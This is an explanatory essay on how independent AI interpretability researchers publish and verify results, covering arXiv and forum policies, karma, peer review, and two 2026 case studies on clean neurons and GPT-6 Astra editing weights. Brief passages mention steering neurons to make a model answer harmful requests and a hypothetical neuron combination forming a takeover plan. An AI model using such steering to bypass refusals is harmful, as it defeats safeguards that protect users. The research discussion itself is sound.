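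arXiv's endorsement rule is harder on people who have no colleagues in the field. *Open Letter* (2026) describes an independent researcher's complaint that the rule puts some groups at a disadvantage. The researcher proposed a provisional route with internal review and, after disclosing a disability, asked for an accommodation. According to the letter, which gives only one side, arXiv replied that it could make no exceptions. The letter is on Zenodo, a general repository that gives each upload a date and a permanent identifier without judging its quality. Anyone who can't find an endorser can also post there.

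Since 1 October 2026, even established authors can submit only two papers per calendar month. According to The Insider (2026), rejected papers count towards this limit, but a joint paper counts only for the person who uploads it. An older limit, in force since 2024, allows each person three papers under consideration at once. Few people working alone will reach either limit. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that the computer science section also refuses review articles and position papers until a journal or conference has accepted them.

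### AI-written submissions

The newer rules are mainly a response to AI-written papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The Insider reports that submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same period. If 300 volunteer moderators had shared the work equally, each would have handled about 135 papers in September 2026.

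Poor submissions to arXiv can make good papers wait days or weeks, according to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council. He told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many of the poor papers.

arXiv lets authors use AI to prepare papers if they disclose significant use and take responsibility for everything in the paper, but they can't list a model as an author. In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Signs of unchecked output include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a reminder to replace made-up numbers with real ones. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept the author's papers before arXiv will. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. arXiv will probably catch careless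 authors more often than dishonest ones, who can delete the chatbot remarks.

SocArXiv, a server for social science, turned away most papers about AI for about three months, partly to ease the pressure on its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026).

Forums have the same problem. LessWrong used to ask people who wrote with AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* acknowledges that this amounted to a ban, enforced mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones. Under the new policy, AI output goes in specially marked blocks. Posts about language models often have to quote AI text as evidence, which the older *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* already allowed.

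LessWrong's moderators receive about a dozen posts a day that seem obviously AI-written, and spend 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, or roughly 25 to 75 seconds per post. A newcomer with a real result should put the model, the main number and the control in the first paragraph. The moderators' comments on rejected posts are public and worth reading before posting. According to *a letter to the editor*, a new member who read them was surprised by how many posts the moderators had rejected as suspected AI text.

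The Effective Altruism Forum, where some AI safety researchers also post, first relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. Some people who had hardly used AI added needless disclosures, while some low-effort AI-written posts opened with a claim that the author had edited them substantially. In July 2026 the forum began labelling posts automatically with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text.

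The developer of the AI detector Pangram estimated that AI wrote about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The company sells the detector, which is a reason for some caution about the figure, but authors can't assume that every review comes from a person who read the paper.

### What forum votes measure

A LessWrong post's score, called karma, is the sum of its readers' votes. Strong votes and votes from members with more karma count for more. If an established member's strong vote is worth 6 points, three such votes outweigh 15 ordinary votes from newcomers. Most outsiders' posts reach the Alignment Forum through LessWrong, when a member or moderator promotes them.

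Readers vote within minutes of reading a post and hardly ever run its code. They can judge whether the post is interesting and clear, and whether they trust the author, but usually not whether the number in the title is right. Votes also depend on the topic and timing. According to MINT Research, the LASR Labs post on activation oracles had 15 karma and no comments on its first day. Those figures are hardly evidence for or against its experiments.

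No published study seems to have tested whether LessWrong karma predicts which interpretability results hold up. Studies in other settings suggest that early votes and famous names affect judgements. In an experiment reported in 2013, Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one upvote as soon as they appeared, which raised their final scores by 25% on average. In 2017 Andrew Tomkins and colleagues found that conference reviewers who could see authors' names, as forum readers nearly always can, were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors and top institutions than reviewers who couldn't.

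Comments are better evidence than votes because other readers can check the reasoning in them. When Nanda corrected Pauls's description of Google DeepMind's work, anyone could confirm that Gemma 2's weights were public. A known researcher's silence is much weaker evidence, since the researcher may never have seen the post.

LessWrong also holds an annual review of posts that are at least a year old. Members nominate posts, review them and vote again. By then a reader may know whether anyone has built on the result, so this vote is probably more informative than the first. But it favours posts that people remember, and nobody has to repeat an experiment before voting.

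### Reading an epistemic status

Many forum posts open with an "epistemic status", a short statement of how confident the author is and why. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* has a fairly detailed one. Its author spent about 20 hours on the project over eight days, as part of an application to Nanda's MATS stream.

The project asked whether single neurons in Gemma 2 2B could explain its answers without a sparse autoencoder. The author ran the model on "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and on the same sentence about San Francisco, then scored each neuron:

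predicted effect = (activation for San Francisco − activation for Dallas) × gradient

The gradient estimates how much a change in the neuron would favour "Sacramento" over "Austin". The author added the activation differences of the highest-scoring neurons to the Dallas run, and in 9 of 12 runs the model then ranked "Sacramento" above "Austin".

The epistemic status has four caveats:

1. The evidence comes from one base model and a few kinds of prompt, mostly with changes at the last token.
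2. The score is an approximation and overpredicts large effects.
3. Many interpretations describe a neuron's role, such as helping to select an answer, instead of a clear concept.
4. The safety results are narrow, because changing the first word of an answer doesn't explain unsafe intent.

The first caveat is the easiest to act on, because a reader can try other prompts or another small model. The second is useful because it comes with numbers. In one early test, the method predicted a change of 7.70 in the difference between the two logits, but the measured change was 5.71, so readers should rely on measured effects and use the score only to choose neurons. The third is harder to use because it doesn't identify which labels are doubtful or how often they are wrong. The fourth is that changing even 2,000 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma didn't stop the model from refusing,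 so nobody should cite the post as a way to control refusal in chat models.

Some of the post's most useful information appears further down and would have been worth mentioning in the epistemic status. The first successful steering experiment came after nine failures with different approaches. The author also tried to make the base model answer harmful requests instead of repeating them, and this failed on four of eight topics. The post reports that the chosen neurons had 221 times the effect of random ones, but that figure comes from a successful trial.

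A commenter raised the more basic problem that the method selects neurons it predicts will have a large effect, so it would be surprising if they didn't beat random ones. The author replied that the more interesting finding was that the selected neurons were also easier to interpret, and rewrote part of the summary to make this clearer. The evidence that they were easier to interpret is weaker. Their activations had sharper peaks, averaging 7.95 on the author's measure compared with 4.13 for all neurons. But the standard deviation among the selected neurons was 11.62, so a few extreme ones could explain much of the difference.

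The author was "reasonably confident" that small sets of influential neurons exist and less confident that the finding generalises, which seems appropriate for 20 hours of work. The author also disclosed using language models to edit the grammar because English isn't their first language.

### A release that others can check

An epistemic status helps readers decide what to doubt, but they need the underlying files to settle the doubt. A good release contains the following:

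| Item | What a reader can test with it |
|---|---|
| Code | Whether the program does what the post describes |
| Exact prompts, including the chat template | Whether the wording, or the way the author filtered the prompts, produced the effect |
| Raw outputs | Whether the scores match what the model wrote, and whether any answers were cut off or incoherent |
| The judge's instructions and full replies | Whether a person would agree with its ratings |
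| Failed and abandoned runs | How many attempts the reported success took |
| Versions of the model, software and judge, and the numerical precision | Whether a different set-up explains a different result |
| Dated log of changes | Whether the author chose the measure of success before seeing the results |

The judge model's replies are easy to overlook when posting a finding. If the judge is a closed model and its developer later withdraws it, a reader who has the saved replies can still label 50 answers by hand and compare those labels with the judge's.

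Storage is rarely an obstacle. Ten thousand answers of 200 tokens each are about 2 million tokens, or roughly 8 megabytes of plain text. An author with only an hour should probably upload the prompts and raw outputs first, because they need little tidying and readers can rescore them without a GPU.

A log can be a plain text file with entries such as "3 March: raised the answer limit from 256 to 5,000 tokens after finding cut-off answers". Software such as Git records dates automatically, but the author can rewrite that history, so a copy on Zenodo is better evidence of what existed on a given date. On arXiv, earlier versions of a paper stay available, although after version 5 an author can post a new version only once a week.

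Forum posts need a log of changes as well. After an author rewrites a summary, as happened with the Gemma post, early criticism in the comments may refer to text that is no longer there. To prevent confusion, the author only needs to add a dated note under the title and state there whether the result changed or only the wording.

### Peer review of an independent researcher's paper

People without an institution can also publish in peer-reviewed venues. Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* (2026) appeared at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, and lists his affiliation as "Independent Researcher" with a Gmail address. He used the open-weight model OpenLLaMA-3B, a public dataset and one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The paper links to his code, and a longer version is on his website.

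Claflin argues that models represent how concepts combine as well as which concepts are present. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. He extended an SAE with a component that learns such combinations, using a linear part and a small nonlinear part. When he trained the SAE and the component together, the error in reconstructing the model's activations fell from 0.275 to 0.162.

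He also replaced the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and measured how far its predictions shifted. The linear part alone reduced that shift by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so adding the nonlinear part to the linear part gained only about one percentage point. The abstract lists "16.5% standalone improvements" for the nonlinear part, but in the results section 16.5% is its share of the total improvement. Someone who read only the abstract could easily overestimate the nonlinear part's contribution.

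The test of whether a combination feature affects the model's output is also limited. It rests mainly on one feature, which Claflin chose from 7,500 because it was the most sensitive to his test sentences, and the key result has a p-value of 0.027. He did compare it with a feature that showed no such sensitivity. The paper is serious work, but its acceptance doesn't settle whether models encode information in the way he proposes.

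AAAI, NeurIPS and TMLR all hide authors' names from reviewers, which helps unknown authors. But the decisions themselves are fairly noisy. In 2014 NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and the committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. If each had accepted 22.5% of the papers at random, which was about the real rate, they would have disagreed on:

2 × 0.225 × 0.775 ≈ 35%

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23% of them. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

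Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later counted the papers' citations. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying the best ones. A rejection is therefore weak evidence against a paper, especially if the reviews don't identify an error.

These experiments measured agreement and influence, not correctness. Raff tried to replicate published papers, which is a closer test of correctness, and succeeded with fewer than two-thirds of them. Reviewers usually have a few weeks and several papers each, so they can notice a missing control but will rarely find a bug in the code.

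### Posting early or waiting

The best argument for posting early is speed, because other people can start building on the work or looking for problems long before a conference could present it. The refusal direction appeared on LessWrong about eight months before the NeurIPS conference, and Conjecture posted its first SAE results nine months before the fuller preprint.

Early posts also get criticism while the author can still use it. A peer reviewer may object in September to a control in an experiment from April, after the author has started another project. The Gemma author got a useful objection from a stranger and could revise the post straight away. Posting on a forum also requires no endorser, registration fee or travel, which matters most to people without an employer to cover the expenses.

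The main drawback is that a claim can become well known before anyone has checked it. Moderators who spend a minute on a post can't prevent this, and a high score may make it worse, since readers can mistake the score for a sign that somebody checked the result. The next section follows two widely read posts from autumn 2026.

Corrections also tend to reach fewer people than the original claims. In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy studied papers from psychology, economics and general science journals that other researchers had tried to replicate. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and only 12% of citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. All of these papers had passed peer review, so waiting for a journal wouldn't have solved the problem, and an author can at least put a correction at the top of their own blog post.

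For most students and small labs, posting early seems better if they release the prompts and outputs with the post and leave untested claims out of the title. They can still submit the work to a workshop or to TMLR afterward, since both generally allow preprints. An author should wait if people might act on the result before anyone could check it, for example if it seems to show that a widely used model is hiding something. Waiting a few days for two critical readers to rerun the main experiment would do little harm compared with people acting on a wrong result.

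## Two claims of autumn 2026 and how they were checked

Two posts about the internals of neural networks reached a wide audience in autumn 2026 without peer review. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability start-up Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word post which argues that most neurons in large models have one understandable function. On 2 November, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can read, repair and write the weights of other networks. Takehi and colleagues released complete logs with their post, while Cammarata left the technical details of his language-model work to a later paper.

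### Why one neuron might respond to cats and cars

In 2020 Cammarata, Chris Olah and others described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model Google built in 2014. The neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became a standard example of polysemanticity.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that concepts have to share neurons, which is the idea behind sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. "Dog" is an activation of 0.5 on the first neuron and 0 on the second, while "apple" is 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

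The arithmetic is simpler if the five concepts are directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. To find out how strongly a concept is present, the network measures how far the activations point in its direction. When only "dog" is present, it gets these readings:

- dog: 1
- the two neighbouring concepts: cos 72° ≈ 0.31
- the other two: cos 144° ≈ −0.81

If the network ignores anything below 0.4, it reads "dog" correctly. But suppose "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart", and the input contains a dog and a heart:

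- apple: 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62
- dog and heart: 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 each

The network now detects an apple that isn't there. This rarely matters if the concepts are rare. When each appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about one input in a thousand. Superposition therefore predicts that concepts sharing a neuron will seldom occur together. They don't need anything else in common.

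*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible cause. A commenter on that post imagined a neuron that tracks entropy, so it activates more when a gas gets warmer and also when two different gases mix. An observer who had never heard of entropy would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata now makes much the same argument about the cat-and-car neuron.

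### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata looked again at the images that activate the neuron for a single thing they might share, and saw a V shape. He told MIT Technology Review that this took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it.

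He thinks most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends during training from one pattern to related ones, and then from those to others. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes his example of a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each pattern is related to the one before it, but the first and last look unrelated because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

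Some neurons look polysemantic, meaning they seem to respond to unrelated things, only because the observer can't read the input. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that responded to "pr", to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. When he translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in both. He accepts that bad tools, bad training and real superposition could also make a neuron look polysemantic, but he thinks superposition is too rare to interfere with studying a network.

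These hypotheses make different predictions. If Cammarata is right, the things that share a neuron should usually be related, and they should appear in order during training, with "iy" before "diy" and "diy" before "do it yourself". An outsider could test this order on the Pythia or OLMo models, whose training checkpoints are public.

The main danger is that people are good at finding themes. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, illustrates how an apparent jumble can have a logic with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which come from Italy. But Italy produces so many things that "made in Italy" would fit almost any list of goods. A better test of a label is whether it predicts how the neuron responds to new cases, including things it should ignore.

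The V-shape label does fairly well on that test. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The evidence would be stronger if someone else listed pointed and rounded objects in advance and then measured the neuron's response to each. InceptionV1 runs on a laptop, so this would be a good student project.

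According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than his original one, that it was not a cat-and-car neuron. The difference can be tested by comparing how strongly the neuron responds to a cat's face and to a plain V of the same size and contrast. If the face activates it much more, the V shape is only part of the explanation.

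### The audit of Qwen3-32B

InceptionV1 is a small, old image model, so the essay's importance for current AI depends on whether its findings hold in language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

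These are percentages of poles, not neurons. If a neuron's positive activations correspond to cooking and its negative ones to tax law, it counts as two clean poles because each has a single meaning. If clean poles were distributed independently, both poles would be clean in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and some of those neurons would still have two unrelated meanings. So the result doesn't show that 90% of neurons have a single meaning.

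Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each and two poles per neuron, or about 3.3 million poles in total. The 2% to 4% he doesn't understand therefore amounts to roughly 66,000 to 131,000 poles.

Deciding whether a pole has "one main job" requires a threshold, and Head Topics notes that the results depend on the thresholds used. Suppose 85 of the 100 passages that activate a pole most strongly are about refunds and 15 are about apologies. The pole has one main job if 80% of the passages must share a topic, but not if 90% must. A label based on the top 100 passages also may not describe the thousands of others that activate the pole only slightly.

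To repeat the audit, an outsider would need the list of poles, the passages, the instructions for labelling them and the rule for what counts as one job. Neither IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* nor Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) mentions a release of any of these, though both report a technical companion paper will follow. No outside replication of the audit seems to have appeared.

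The obstacle is the lack of Cammarata's definition, not the cost. Without it, an outsider who got 60% instead of 90% couldn't tell whether his estimate was wrong or their own rule was stricter. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, running 100 million tokens through Qwen3-32B takes about four and a half hours and costs around $20. Showing a judge model 5,000 tokens of passages for each of 500 poles would add about $12.

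### From 1.7% to 70%

The essay also compares new and old results on GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, he and his colleagues could interpret 1.7% of them. Hindustan Times reports that, with modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

A sample of 500 is large enough for this purpose. The standard error is:

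√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.02

The 95% margin is about twice that, or four percentage points, so if the sample was random and the grading correct, the figure for the whole model is probably between 66% and 74%. The increase from 1.7% is too large to be due to chance.

The change in grading might explain a lot of it. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and a language model then used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The score measured how closely the predicted activations matched the real ones. About 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, which roughly means the explanation accounted for at least half the variation in activation.

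That test measures how well an explanation predicts activations, while the new figure is about whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron could pass either test and fail the other. The explanation "cat faces and car fronts" might predict a neuron's activity very well but describe two meanings. "V shapes" might describe one meaning but predict activity badly, because the neuron responds strongly to some V shapes and hardly at all to others.

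Even within the 2023 study, the result depended heavily on the test. The 1.7% came from a mixture of random passages and the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. On random passages alone, only 0.2% of the same neurons, with the same explanations, scored above 0.7.

A fairer comparison would apply both tests to the same 500 neurons, using both the old and the new explanations. How much better the new explanations did on the 2023 test would indicate how much of the rise came from better explanations rather than from the new definition.

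The new grading also needs a control for judges who find themes in anything. A researcher could mix the strongest passages from two randomly chosen neurons, present them as one neuron, and count how often the judge finds a single main job. Suppose it does so for 40% of these artificial neurons, and never misses a real one. If *p* is the true share of neurons with one job, then:

0.7 = *p* + 0.4 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.5

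A judge this lenient would turn 50% into 70%. Even 50% would be far above 1.7%, so some of the improvement is probably real. Language models write much better explanations now than they did in 2023, and the "pr" neuron shows how an explanation can improve when someone looks more closely.

thezvi objects that there was no like-for-like increase from 1.7% to 90%. IBTimes UK and Head Topics both put the old GPT-2 XL result next to the new Qwen3-32B one. That comparison changes the model, the unit of counting and the test all at once, so it says almost nothing about how much progress the field has made.

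### Praise, objections and replies

The essay was well timed, because sparse autoencoders had already disappointed many people, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes. Cammarata offered the simpler approach of studying a model's own neurons directly.

Some of the praise was extravagant. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Ball, who also works at OpenAI, suggested that its publication might be one of the most important days in deep learning. In his longer article, though, he allowed that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what they mean for the field. thezvi quotes Evžen Wybitul, who observed that much of the excitement came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers,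 including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine. Gao had worked with Cammarata on the 2023 study.

Neel Nanda disputes the central claim. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Part of the dispute is factual, and researchers could settle it by giving several people the same passages and measuring how often they agree. The rest depends on the definition. Cammarata would treat "iy" and "do it yourself" as grouped meanings of one neuron, while a stricter reader could reasonably count them as two separate meanings.

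Other objections concern how much the finding matters. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, says Christopher Potts considers the post little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that the post gives the public an unrealistic impression. Nanda called it interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture.

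Hilton's 0.01% doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because labelling a neuron is much easier than explaining what the network does with it. Qwen3-32B has around 20,000 parameters for every MLP neuron, and a label such as "refunds" doesn't explain what they do. Errors also accumulate. If an answer depends on 20 neurons and each label has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is:

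0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Cammarata would probably reply that the errors aren't independent. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw or crossword, where each correct piece limits what the others can be, so understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding a selected part. This is plausible, but he presents the strongest version, that studying neurons may be most of what researchers need, as highly speculative. The comparison also depends on early labels being mostly right, since a wrong answer in a crossword makes its neighbours harder to solve.

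Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Labels for the two neurons wouldn't reveal the plan. Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He also says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that the news is not a full solution.

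Neurons are also only one part of a transformer. Before the essay appeared, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, had already described MLPs as fairly sparse and tractable. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports his prediction that researchers would need other tools for attention and the residual stream. Superposition could be common in the residual stream if concepts share directions there, even if every MLP neuron represented exactly one concept.

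Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February, benefits if people believe that interpretability is becoming easier. But Cammarata is arguing against an interpretation he helped establish, which makes the essay somewhat more credible. His claim about neurons deserves a proper test. Reactions that treated interpretability as nearly solved went well beyond his evidence.

### Astra's repair of a looping model

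For the best-known result in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small reasoning model that often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra could examine the weights in a Python session and run the model a limited number of times on practice problems. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Инк, a Russian business site.

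Astra traced the loops to one direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 add to the residual stream, and subtracted that direction from part of their weights. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. A common way to make such an edit is to apply the earlier direction-removal formula to the weights instead of the activations, which makes the removal permanent.

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reports the results with 50 practice runs:

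| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the 32,768-token limit | 93% | 33% |

Most of the improvement came from the model finishing more of its answers, as the last row shows. Before the edit, it finished only about 7% of its MATH-500 answers, yet 7.9% of all answers were correct, so a few of the cut-off ones must have contained a correct solution. Most of the finished ones were probably correct too. After the edit, it finished about 67%, and 48.1% of all answers were correct. Nothing suggests that the model had become better at the mathematics itself.

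Takehi and colleagues say this themselves, and they tested it on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops. Astra raised the model's MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. This is a useful control, though Gemma 3 270M also differs from Qwen3.5-0.8B in size and design.

It is less clear how reliably Astra can do this. Takehi and colleagues ran Astra once at each budget. With 25 practice runs, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, and IFEval reached 39.9%, below the 49.0% it reached with 10. Single runs would be more convincing if the scores rose steadily with the budget. The results may have been lucky at 50 or unlucky at 25, and only repeated sessions could show which.

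Maier also points out that the post doesn't compare the edit with simpler ways to stop the loops. The obvious baseline is to change the sampling settings, since Qwen's documentation warns that the model tends to loop under the ones used. Testing this on 500 problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens each, would generate at most 16.4 million tokens. An RTX 4090 producing 3,000 tokens a second would finish in about an hour and a half, for less than $2.

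### The other seven experiments

Maier sorted all eight experiments by the strength of their evidence. He put the Qwen repair in the stronger group, along with three experiments in which Astra repaired or wrote networks that play games. In the table, PPO is a standard method for training a network by trial and error.

| Task | Result | Maier's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a network that drives a car up a ramp | From 0 of 256 attempts to 1,024 of 1,024 | Stronger |
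| Write networks for three simple video games | Far better than PPO at Breakout, close at Asterix, about 60% of its score at Seaquest | Stronger |
| Write a network for 9×9 Go | Won 81–84% of games against small PPO networks, with 50 practice runs | Stronger |
| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 | Weaker |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 3 of 3 | Weaker |
| Name the language of a small text model | 6 of 6 attempts, on three models | Weaker |
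| Tell which of two models is sycophantic | 0 of 4 from weights alone, 3 of 3 with attention patterns | Weaker |

The Breakout measurement is strong, but it is poor evidence for the broader claim. Astra wrote the network by designing a procedure (work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and turning it into weights. That takes skill, but it doesn't show that Astra can understand trained weights. Maier would have liked a comparison with the same procedure written as ordinary code.

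Luck could explain some of the small experiments' results more easily than others. Guessing would pick the sycophantic model in all three pairs one time in eight, and Astra had already failed four times under the original rules. With the text models, Astra chose among three languages and was right six times out of six. The odds of doing this by chance are 1 in 27 if the three models are treated as the independent cases. Treating all six attempts as independent would make the odds 1 in 729, but repeated attempts on the same model may well give the same answer.

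Luck is unlikely to explain the correct answers on the games. Guessing at random among the four games would get all four right only once in 256 tries, and the prompt didn't even list them. The more serious limitation is that Takehi and colleagues built these small games themselves and labelled the network's inputs as agent, moving objects, reward targets and obstacles. Success with four labelled toy networks is weak evidence of success with a network that has billions of weights and no labels.

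In the best result from the weaker group, Astra identified the attention heads that copy earlier text in all three language models, and its answers matched the measured ones exactly. Maier notes that Astra used a method human researchers had already published. The result is therefore good evidence that Astra can apply a known technique, but it doesn't support the post's suggestion that these abilities may exceed what people can do.

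### What people checked in the first few days

The published logs contain every prompt, reply and piece of code from the reported experiments, along with the evaluations and summaries of Astra's reasoning. Takehi and colleagues also released the exact changes to Qwen's weights. Maier reports that by 5 November an engineer at Hugging Face had rebuilt the edited model from the logs and re-run its evaluation.

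In the terms used earlier, this is a reproduction. It tests whether these particular changes to the weights have the reported effect, but not whether Astra would find them again in a new session. Testing that would require access to Astra, a closed model, and perhaps another 20 hours for each attempt.

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, tried the game experiment on 3 November, the day after the original post appeared. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes how he gave the published prompts to a 17 GB compressed copy of an open-weight model on his laptop. The model correctly named Pac-Man after 46 minutes, Breakout after 52 and Pong after 65. When he wrote his post, it was still working on Freeway, which he expected to be harder because the game is less famous. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which he ran through a hosted service, also recognised Breakout.

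This was a generalisation test, and it succeeded within its limited scope. It makes the result more believable but less impressive, because a model that fits on a laptop can do at least part of what the post presented as a striking ability of GPT-6 Astra.

Willison also confirmed that the four prompts were identical apart from the weights. This partly answers the worry about the labels, because identical labels can't reveal which game a network plays. That information must come from the weights, though the labels make it much easier to interpret. Removing the labels or shuffling the order of the inputs would show how much they help.

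Critics also disputed the post's framing. Matthew Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing library spaCy, called it misleading because it combines two abilities. In some experiments Astra reads numbers without tools, while in others it writes and runs code to analyse a network, as it did with Qwen. Sean Goedecke went through the Qwen repair and argued that Astra had taken the same steps as a human machine-learning researcher. Willison agrees that the two abilities should be treated separately.

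Both criticisms are of the claim in the post's title that language models can "natively" read and write weights, not of the 48.1% figure. If Astra found the faulty direction by running code, the experiment is a good example of automated interpretability research, and "native" is the wrong word for it. The experiment could still be important, since an AI system that can do a day of a researcher's work might be very useful to a student or a small lab.

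### Why one claim was easier to check

The MIT post was easier to check partly because its claim, that the edited model scores about 48% on MATH-500, can be tested by running the benchmark. Deciding whether a neuron has one main function takes judgement, so even a complete release from Cammarata would have left room for disagreement.

Releasing the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons with their passages and grades would still have changed the argument. Nanda could have pointed to particular neurons that looked polysemantic, and others could have counted how many of the grades they agreed with. Instead, people argued mostly about definitions and significance. Outsiders can already test the V-shape neuron, because InceptionV1 is public, but the 90% and 70% estimates depend on choices that only Cammarata and his colleagues can disclose.

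The logs also made the MIT post easier to criticise. Maier could report the weak result at 25 practice runs, the four failures to spot the sycophantic model and Astra's low confidence about the text models because Takehi and colleagues had published them. A reader who only counted known weaknesses might therefore trust the MIT post less than an essay with few published details, which would penalise researchers for disclosing more.

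Press coverage mostly repeated the limits stated in the posts. Two days after Cammarata's essay, Exame called it a hypothesis that didn't show AI systems were fully understandable. The headline of Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo* suggested that a scientist thought he was close to solving the problem, but the article described an ambitious hypothesis. Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile că ar putea* was less restrained and quoted an analyst saying that it was hard to overstate how big the discovery might be.

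Reports on the MIT post were fairly accurate. The Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explained that Astra hadn't given Qwen mathematical ability it lacked, and described the failed attempt to improve Gemma. Инк and *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, from China's IT之家, covered both points too. *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, from the Czech site Root.cz, left out Gemma but said that the gain came mostly from removing an existing fault, and stressed that other researchers could use the logs to check the work.

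None of these four reports mentioned that a session with 25 practice runs had raised the MATH-500 score only to 14.1%. The mistakes about Cammarata's essay also took some work to find, such as noticing that the 1.7% and the 90% came from different models. Journalists on a one-day deadline will probably repeat a limitation the author states clearly and miss one they would have to calculate. Authors who want accurate coverage should put the least flattering comparison near the main result.

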